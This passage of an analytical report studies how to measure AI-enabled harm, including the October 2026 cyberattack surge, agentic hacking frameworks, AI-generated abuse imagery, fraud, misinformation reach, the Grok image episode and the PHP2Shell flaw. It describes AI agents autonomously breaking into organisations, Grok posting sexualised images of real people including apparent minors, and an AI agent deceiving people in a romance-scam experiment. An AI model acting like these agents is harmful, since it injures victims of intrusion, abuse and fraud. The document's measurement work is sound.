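Sometimes a step that AI doesn't make cheaper limits the attack. An e-mail campaign has to keep buying new internet domains, because spam filters learn to block those that send too much. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per e-mail, so even a free model would not make their messages as cheap as old-fashioned spam. For thieves who steal bank passwords, Herley identified the limit as a shortage of people willing to pass on the stolen money. A group that can't recruit more of them gains little from stealing passwords more cheaply, although it may be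 able to steal the same number with fewer staff and keep the savings.

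## Volume: how many attempts, outputs and victims

Cheaper attempts add to volume only if offenders use the savings to make more of them. Finding out whether they do requires counting, and people who write about AI misuse often confuse four different counts.

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI to write 1,000 messages and sends 400 of them. Four people lose money, and one of them tells the police. That makes 1,000 outputs, 400 attempts, four victims and one report. If the police then introduce an online reporting form and all four victims use it, reports quadruple even though the fraudster has done nothing new.

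| Count | What it measures | How it can rise while the others do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | things an AI produces, such as messages, images or lists of software flaws | a user generates ten drafts and uses one |
| Attempts | tries at causing harm | defences stop all the extra tries |
| Victims | people or organisations harmed | one attempt reaches more of them, or a larger share of attempts succeed |
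| Reports | cases that someone tells an authority, hotline or company about | reporting gets easier, or several people report one event |

Outputs can far outnumber attempts. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes an AI system that confirmed 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, almost all previously unreported. The security company Palo Alto Networks ran the system for research, so none of those outputs was an attack.

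Victims can also far outnumber attempts. On 13 November 2026 an attack on one Japanese company, Plaid, caused data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

### More actors or more attempts per actor

The number of attacks can double because twice as many gangs are active or because each gang attacks twice as often. Most published counts don't distinguish between the two, partly because investigators often don't know who was behind an incident.

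The number of copies of an attack tool running is a rough proxy for the number of actors. In autumn 2026, many hackers took up free "agentic frameworks", programs that give a team of AI agents a target and coordinate their work. In November, TechRadar (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 1,400 copies of one framework exposed on the internet. In December, The Hacker News (2026) reported 8,427 copies, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the framework. The two searches may have used different methods, so the growth between them is uncertain.

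These figures are better evidence of how widely the tool has spread than of how many attackers there are. The larger figure counts internet addresses, and one hacker can run several copies. Some copies may belong to security staff, since developers originally built such frameworks to test defences. At least a tenth of the copies in the November search ran alongside other malicious tools. Many of the people running the rest may also be attackers, but they may have been attackers before the framework existed.

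The evidence on attempts per actor is more direct. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group use the same framework to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. Another group used a different framework for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Neither figure comes with a baseline for the group's earlier activity, and many of the organisations targeted may not have become victims.

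The number of attempts depends on what counts as one. If an agent tries every system a company has connected to the internet, that could count as one attempt or several hundred. Counting the organisations targeted avoids this problem.

Hackers can also make more attempts without paying for them by stealing access to AI models. According to Sabin, Amazon observed attackers doing this and using the stolen access to find more login details. Each success can therefore give them computing power for further attempts.

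### The surge of October 2026

Reuters asked 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms about October 2026. Organisations call incident-response firms after a break-in. Most of the 16 firms reported sharp rises, and many put the increase between 30 and 100 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The table gives the figures that named firms supplied for that month.

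| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuidePoint Security | calls from regular customers up fivefold | not stated |
| Sygnia | attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | incidents more than doubled | average for 2026 |
| Kroll | up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | incidents or critical cases up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
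| LevelBlue | up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | incidents flat | a year earlier |

Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, says the same survey showed that breaches had "doubled", which is the top of the range. No single percentage describes these figures well, because the firms counted different things and compared them with different periods.

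A comparison with October 2025 includes a whole year of growth. An increase of 3 per cent a month compounds to about 43 per cent over a year, so steady growth could produce Rapid7's figure without a surge in October 2026. Rapid7's vice president, Christiaan Beek, described "a year-long climb in volume". Cisco's comparison with the rest of 2026 is better evidence of a recent jump.

Requests for help can rise faster than break-ins, because a victim rejected by one firm may call a second and a third. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. But rejections can rise much faster than requests. For example, a firm that can handle 100 cases a month turns away nobody when it gets 95 requests, but it turns away 30 victims if requests rise by 37 per cent to 130.

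Segal also described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom, to which the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." If the reply was honest, the gang had more victims than it could handle, and collecting the money had become its bottleneck. That would suggest more successful attempts per actor, because new gangs would not keep an existing one busy. But this is one anecdote, and the gang might have had other reasons to stall.

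Accounts from the firms that disagreed suggest the surge was uneven. Beek said lower-level intrusions were spiking but severe incidents had stayed level, and was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose 23 per cent, so each incident apparently took more work. The firms may serve different kinds of customer. A firm that has gained customers will also see more incidents even if crime has not increased, and none of the figures adjusts for this.

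### Official figures from Britain and Japan

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figures. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC believes the AI frameworks used in these attacks work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers and cost little to run, but exploit no new weaknesses.

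In September, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This was still true on 3 November, when *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) appeared. Hackers who already made many attacks may have started using AI for them, which would have increased the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Or victims may have taken weeks to discover and report break-ins. The Reuters figures for October favour the second explanation.

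AI may also have changed how many attacks defenders notice. The NCSC called the frameworks noisy and easy to detect. If defenders used to detect 20 per cent of attacks and now detect 40 per cent, the number of detected attacks doubles even if the total stays the same.

Counts of serious attacks had also risen steeply before the frameworks of autumn 2026 came into wide use. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. That 129 per cent increase exceeds most of those in the Reuters survey. The rate then stayed at about four a week, as The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports.

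Japan has much more detailed figures. Businesses there must report certain actual or suspected leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The next table comes from the Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over 100,000 people |
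| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

Reports grew by about 13 per cent a month between April and September. At that pace, there would have been about 175 reports in the first 16 days of October. The actual number was nearly five times as high, a jump that a gradual trend can't explain.

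The number of attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients can produce many reports. Such break-ins became much more common that autumn. A private survey cited by Jiji Press found fewer than ten a month at business cloud providers until the summer, but 52 in November, out of 237 breaches in all.

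Another count for October is far lower than the regulator's. The Turkish news site Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents for the whole month, up 138 per cent on September. Duplicate reports might explain part of the gap. Both counts show a large rise, but the regulator's grew by a factor of five and Haberler's by a factor of 2.4.

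The Japanese data don't match Rapid7's observation that severe incidents had stayed level. Leaks affecting more than 100,000 people made up about 5 or 6 per cent of reports in both September and early October, so large leaks increased about as fast as small ones. This comparison is tentative because the number of people affected was still unknown in nearly a quarter of the October reports.

The number of victims depends heavily on a few cases. The regulator's total for April to mid-October is about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the total counts many people more than once. Six of the 2,094 reports each involved more than ten million people, so 0.3 per cent of reports account for at least 23 per cent of the total.

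### How these sources attribute the rise to AI

The Japanese regulator's table doesn't record whether attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but that description can't come from the table. In the Reuters survey, experts attribute the surge to free agentic tools, but the firms' published percentages cover all incidents, whether or not they involved AI.

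The NCSC and CrowdStrike both refer specifically to AI-assisted attacks. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 per cent in 2025. But this category is defined by the attacker, so the count could rise even if no one made more attacks than before. If a gang makes 100 attacks every year and CrowdStrike first classes it as AI-enabled in 2025, all 100 of that year's attacks could join the category.

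A few sources examine cases individually. One is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database that grades each operation by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries for operations since the start of 2023, of which 146 were confirmed, 110 had strong evidence and 33 were suspected. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to that date. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 operations in 2024 and in 79 of the 177 in 2026.

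The database is good evidence that attackers are using AI in more demanding ways, but poor evidence of how many attacks there are. It includes only publicly reported attacks and counts each operation once, so an operation against 200 organisations gets one entry, the same as an operation against one. Only 57 of the entries have reports from two or more independent publishers.

Case evidence gives some support to the view that AI drove the October surge. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The NCSC had also predicted that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest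 security fixes, which fits the agency's current observation that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses. However, hackers relied on known weaknesses long before AI.

AI probably caused a substantial part of the October rise, though nobody has yet measured how much. The jump in Japan was too abrupt for ordinary growth, the tools had just become widely available, and investigators have identified AI use in many individual attacks. But Sabin describes an attack that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day with no sign of AI, so a large number of victims is not in itself evidence of AI use.

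### Sexual image abuse

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed, confirmed AI-generated material in 245 reports in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. The 2024 reports contained 7,644 images, or about 31 each, so the apparent scale depends heavily on whether one counts reports or images.

AI-generated videos increased even more sharply. The charity's analysts found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Video generators improved greatly over that period, so a real increase is very likely. The exact ratio means little because the 2024 count was so small and the analysts find some of the material by searching for it. A few prolific offenders could also have made most of the videos. The true number of videos is certainly higher, since analysts see only part of what circulates and may mistake the most realistic fakes for real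 recordings.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs the hotline to which American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they find. It received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, about 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The roughly fifteenfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 does not necessarily mean that offenders made fifteen times as much material with AI.

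That conclusion would be wrong because, as Bloomberg reported in January 2026, the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models and found matches with known abuse material. The reports were "AI-related" because Amazon planned to train AI on the data. Many of the images were presumably photographs of real abuse, made without AI.

The million reports therefore do not measure how many images people made with AI, how many people made them or how many children they depict. Amazon also said it had set its scan to flag too much rather than too little, so some matches were false. Because the company did not say where it had obtained the material, the hotline could not use the reports to find offenders or victims. A useful yearly series would count training data, generated images and failed requests to generate images separately.

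Neither organisation's figures cover adults. Researchers can sometimes count sexual images of adults that people post publicly, as many did during the Grok episode of early 2026, but not images that stay on someone's phone.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims of online crime, most of them American. Complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 in 2023 to 860,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. In 2025 both increased, to just over a million complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses.

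The 2025 report also gave separate figures for complaints linked to AI, which the 2024 report did not. There were about 22,000 of these, or about 2 per cent of all complaints, and they involved nearly $900 million in losses, or about 4 per cent of the total. These figures cover only one year, so they can't show a trend.

Counts of AI-enabled fraud depend largely on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A victim may realise later that a voice was cloned, when the real relative answers the phone, but usually can't tell whether an AI wrote a fluent e-mail. The count therefore probably misses most fraud in which AI only wrote or translated text, which may be the most common use of AI in fraud. A few victims may also mistake a good human impersonator for AI.

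The number of fraud victims can rise even when the number of reports does not. The US Federal Trade Commission received about 2.6 million fraud reports from consumers in each of 2023 and 2024, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. AI could have contributed by making scams more convincing, but so could a shift towards more effective kinds of scam, or people who lost nothing becoming less likely to report. The agency mainly categorises reports by type of scam, contact method and payment method, so any role for AI has to be inferred.

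### Biology

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to form a time series. The best-known modern cases, such as the American anthrax letters of 2001, are years or decades apart. Failed and abandoned attempts may never become public.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

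Observers could not soon tell from experience whether such a fivefold increase had happened. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only slightly more likely at an annual risk of 0.3 per cent (0.997¹⁰, or about 97 per cent) than at 1.5 per cent (0.985¹⁰, or about 86 per cent). Even at 1.5 per cent, the chance of seeing at least one would take about 46 years to reach 50 per cent.

The forecasts estimate the chance of a disaster, which combines the number of attempts with their success rate and the harm they cause, so they don't show whether the experts expected more attempts or more successful ones. The median expert also did not expect models to reach the specified level until about 2030, but tests in 2025 found that one already had. Their estimate of the consequences could still be right despite that mistake about timing. However, forecasters in another of the institute's surveys greatly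 overestimated how many novices would complete Active Site's laboratory tasks with AI, which is a reason for caution about how forecasters convert test scores into real ability.

### What would show that AI caused a rise

A comparison group would help rule out other causes of an increase. Suppose complaints about online fraud rise from 1,000 to 1,500, while complaints about stolen paper cheques, where AI is little help, rise from 1,000 to 1,200. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, online complaints would have reached 1,200, and AI may explain the other 300. The comparison fails if cheque thieves have moved into online fraud, because that lowers cheque complaints and raises online ones. For hacking, analysts could compare break-ins through systems exposed to the internet, which AI agents can search quickly, with breaches that begin with a stolen laptop or a bribed employee.

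A tool's release date can also help show whether the tool increased attacks. If it did, the rise should start soon after the release, and first in the kinds of attack that the tool makes easier. October 2026 is a difficult case because, at around the same time, free frameworks were spreading, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and news of large breaches may have prompted other companies to check their own systems. Daily counts by type of attack would separate these causes better than monthly totals.

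Traces of AI use include prompts left on a server, an AI company's logs, and malicious software that contacts a model while it runs. They can show that an attacker used AI in a particular case, but the same attacker might have carried out the attack without it. Combining traces with totals partly solves this problem.

Suppose an incident-response firm handles 100 cases a month, none with traces of AI. Later it handles 160 a month, 70 with traces and 90 without. The fall in cases without traces, from 100 to 90, suggests that about ten of the AI cases replaced ordinary attacks and the other 60 were additional. If the later total were still 100, 70 of them with traces, AI would have changed how people attacked without increasing the number of attacks. A report that counted only AI-assisted attacks would give 70 in both cases.

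The firms in the Reuters survey could publish figures of this kind, since they examine victims' systems after each break-in. They would have to search equally hard for traces of AI use before and after the supposed rise, and report how many customers they had in each period. Some attackers would still leave no traces, so the number of AI-assisted cases would be a minimum.

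## Distribution: how harmful output reaches people and systems

One fraudulent message can reach one person or ten million. This reach, the factor r in the identity, often has little to do with AI, because most harmful output travels through existing channels such as social networks, advertising systems or software that millions of websites share. A contagious disease can spread without such channels because infected people pass it on.

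### Reach of the output and diffusion of the tool

Suppose only one pupil in a school of 500 has an AI image generator, and he uses it to fake a picture of the head teacher asleep at her desk, which he shows to one friend. If all the other pupils then get the generator and do the same, 500 pupils have the tool, but each picture still has one viewer. If the first pupil instead posts his picture in the school's group chat, it has hundreds of viewers even though he is still the only one with the generator.

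In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched the Apple and Google app stores for apps that could undress women in photographs, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 47 such apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people had downloaded them more than 705 million times in total. Both companies later removed some of the apps.

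The download figure is a poor measure of abuse because many of the apps were face-swapping or general image tools, which most users may have installed for other reasons.

Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, had difficulty finding blatant undressing apps in the same two stores. The two findings may be compatible, since an app can undress people without advertising that it does.

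Toolmakers also need to attract users. Marsh describes accounts on X that offer undressing services, rank the available tools or run competitions with free credits as prizes. Paid advertising on Facebook and Instagram brings more users to the tools. The reach of an advert increases the diffusion of the tool it promotes.

### The argument that reach limits misinformation

The best-known argument that production is not the bottleneck concerns false news. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their case about quantity has five premises:

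1. False content affects people only if they see it.
2. People have limited attention, so only a limited number of items can spread widely.
3. Misinformation was already cheap to make, and much of it already goes unnoticed.
4. People who want misinformation can already find it.
5. Generative AI will not make many more people want it, and does not make it cheaper to reach those who don't.

If all five are true, making more misinformation adds little to the amount that people consume.

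The evidence for the fourth premise is fairly good. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group differ from other users in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not in having better access. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

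AI might also make each item more convincing, which would raise p instead of n. Simon and colleagues reply that most people would never see the improved items. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before the overall balance favoured misinformation. But that is a very demanding test of harm, because a false rumour can ruin one person's reputation without changing that balance.

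The fifth premise is the weakest, because AI can help people get attention as well as write. Propagandists often repeat one message across many accounts, since repetition makes a claim seem truer. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how AI could reword the message each time so the copies don't look identical. In 2023, Simon and colleagues set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, calling it speculative. In a later romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI agent kept up a week of friendly conversation with people who mostly took it for human.

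Still, real campaigns seem to struggle for an audience. Meta found, according to CyberScoop, that genuine users of its platforms did little to amplify one Russian campaign's fake news outlets. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, e-mails its AI-made fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. A debunking at least puts the fake in front of the fact-checker's readers, and a group with a large audience of its own would have less reason to seek that exposure.

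The 2024 elections were also roughly consistent with the argument. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that traditional sources of influence overshadowed generative AI that year. This is good evidence about the tools of 2024, but weaker for agents that can run many accounts by themselves.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a propaganda site, before and after it started using AI. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to an influence operation with ties to Russia. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. From then on, they used a language model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named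 OpenAI's GPT-3.

The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in a busy period earlier that year. Wack and colleagues chose that period because the site had been unusually quiet in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out other changes at the operation, such as new staff.

To test whether quality suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets made readers noticeably more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. In terms of the identity, n rose and p stayed about the same.

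Wack and colleagues did not measure r. Their results show that AI removed a limit on production, but not that more people read the site. If Simon and colleagues are right, 2.4 times as many articles would bring far fewer than 2.4 times as many readers. Testing this would require the site's visitor records.

Most of what little is known about the site's reach comes from a few invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The site published nearly 23,000 articles between April and November 2023, and more than a dozen were invented stories like this one. The others probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, AI may have helped the invented stories spread by making the whole site more believable. The survey would have missed this effect because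 it tested readers' reactions to individual articles, not to the whole site.

Audience size depends only loosely on output, as an older Russian campaign shows. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, about 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of their work on the 2016 US election, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. DC Weekly averaged about 660 articles a week over the eight months of the study, about two-thirds of the agency's peak output, but there is no sign that its audience was close to two-thirds as large.

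### Harm aimed at one person

The argument about misinformation doesn't apply well to harms aimed at one person. A fake nude seen by 30 classmates can still harm a schoolgirl, even if public attention is limited and few other people want to see such pictures. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nonconsensual pornography harms women disproportionately even if it does not scale up, and they also name identity theft and scams as problems.

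Counting viewers is also a poor way to measure the harm of image abuse, because the harm depends partly on who the viewers are. A victim may be hurt more if thirty people who know her see the images than if 30,000 strangers do. For propaganda, by contrast, the number of viewers matters most.

The hardest case for the idea of reach is a sexual image that someone makes and never shows to anybody. One way to set out the disagreement is to divide the harm of an image into two parts:

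**harm per image = c + v × s**

Here c is the harm done by making the image, v is the number of other people who see it, and s is the average harm each of them adds. If nobody else sees the image, v is zero and the total harm is c.

Some people would set c at zero, because someone who never learns of the picture never suffers from it, just as with a private fantasy or a drawing in a locked drawer. Others would compare it to a hidden camera, since most people think a landlord who secretly films his tenant wrongs her even if she never finds out. The comparison is imperfect because the camera records her real body and the generator only guesses at it, but anyone who later sees a realistic picture may take it for a photograph.

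Even if c is zero, a stored image can leak. Suppose 1,000 people each keep one such image, and each image has a 1 per cent chance of leaking to 500 viewers. The expected total is 5,000 viewings, the same as if ten people had each deliberately shared an image with 500 others. The owner can also use an image for blackmail, which causes harm even if the image is never shared. Analysts who treat unshared images as harmless should therefore at least estimate how often they leak.

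Laws on sexual images of children often avoid the question by banning creation and possession as well as sharing.

### Grok in January 2026

Image generators usually leave it to the user to publish the result, but in January 2026 X's chatbot, Grok, was both generating images and publishing them. Grok had a public account on X, and a new editing feature let users alter other people's photographs. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

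Such requests multiplied in late December 2025 and surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

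Two estimates of how many of the images were sexual differ considerably. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about three million. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

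Sampling error matters little for the larger figure, because a sample of 20,000 should put the estimate within about 30,000 of the true total. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 cases. Sampling error gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error.

The definition of a sexualised image affects the total more. The Center counted pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not check whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so the three million is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of abusive ones must be lower.

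Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Much of the gap between this estimate and the Center's total of three million arises because the Center also counted men and children. The Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two analyses agree quite closely about women.

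A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 2 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share for children, but the two figures are not directly comparable because AI Forensics counted every image of a young person, sexualised or not.

All three analyses count images, which measures volume, but none estimates how many people saw each image. Many of the images may have had few viewers, but Grok posted them in reply to the original photograph, where the woman and her followers were likely to see them. One large forum for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, but a victim's friends would not normally have visited it.

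Publishing the images may also have increased their number, because every picture Grok posted showed other users that the feature existed and what to ask for. The nonprofit's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that earlier undressing tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. All three changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much each contributed.

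X restricted the feature in two stages:

- On 8 January it limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Those who paid could still undress people, as Futurism pointed out.
- On 14 January it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal.

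Afterwards Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. The second restriction thus mainly removed the audience, while users kept the tool. That probably spared many women public humiliation, but it did less for people whose images users made privately. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

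The restrictions also came too late for images already in circulation. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly available on 15 January. Even after X had removed a post, a direct link could still open the image.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X later in January.

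### Scam advertising

Fraudsters can reach people by buying adverts. An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram pays Meta, which owns both, and Meta's software chooses who sees the advert. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts, which had clear signs of fraud, every day, or about four for each daily user.

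Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain that they were committing fraud, and charged higher prices to those it only suspected. A spokesman told Reuters that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. The figures are therefore uncertain, though they came from a company that can see every advert it shows.

The documents also allow a rough estimate of what a fraudster pays to reach people. Meta put its yearly revenue from the higher-risk adverts at about $7 billion. If that revenue came from the same 15 billion adverts a day, advertisers paid about $1.30 per thousand showings. Showing one advert a million times would then cost about $1,300. If a person charged $100 to design the advert, using free AI instead would cut the fraudster's total bill by only about 7 per cent. Showing the same advert 10,000 times would cost about $13,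 so free AI would save most of the total.

Generative AI can raise the success rate of scam adverts, for example by faking a celebrity's endorsement. It could also produce many versions of an advert, so that a new one is ready when Meta removes the last. But Meta's advertising system supplies the reach whether a person or an AI made the advert. It also helps to choose the victims, because it shows people adverts that match their interests, so those who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them. This matching software is also a kind of AI, but fraudsters had its help before they had chatbots, so it should be part of the baseline when measuring what generative AI has added.

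### One flaw in software that everyone shares

Many organisations run copies of the same programs. Once a hacker has a working attack on a shared program, a script can try it on every copy connected to the internet. A burglar usually has to start again at each house, but could use one method on a million houses if they all had the same faulty lock.

PHP, a free programming language for building web pages, runs roughly three-quarters of the websites whose language can be identified, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. Both had been in the software for more than a decade.

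*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit pointed out one of the PHP bugs in 2024, but that nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and that work on a fix repeatedly stalled. In August 2026 the security company Calif found a way with the help of a language model. Another company, Wiz, independently did the same, also using AI. AI supplied the skill and labour, but the number of potential targets was enormous because people had been choosing PHP for three decades.

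The developers released the fix on 21 October, and many experts expected mass break-ins. Governments took websites offline as a precaution. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. On 23 October Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later.

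Millions of attempts may have come from very few people. Cloudflare apparently counted each try against each website, so one hacker whose script contacted a million sites would add a million to the total. In the identity, this counts as one attempt with an r of one million.

The first convincing evidence of successful attacks came on 24 October from decoy servers, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Researchers at the AI company Perplexity saw an intruder run commands on theirs (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws. Even then, researchers had not seen mass break-ins, according to Alspach (2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

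*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) gives two reasons why so little happened. The flaws were hard to use, which kept p low. The developers had also given the fix to the largest web-hosting companies before announcing it, which reduced the number of vulnerable servers before most hackers knew what to look for. A few hosts run many websites, so the concentration that makes shared software dangerous also let the fix spread quickly.

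The fix spread more slowly elsewhere. Large organisations can install an update immediately, but small businesses often have nobody to install it. The internet-scanning company Censys found that about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers that reported a PHP version were running one too old to get an official fix. Some of these may have been safe, because software vendors also supplied their own patched packages. The rest would remain vulnerable to any hacker who later got the attack to work reliably.

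Hackers can also reach many victims by breaking into one company that serves many others, as in the November attack on Plaid that affected about 2,200 businesses. In both cases the number of victims depends more on how society has arranged its computers than on how capable the attacker's AI is.

### Contagion

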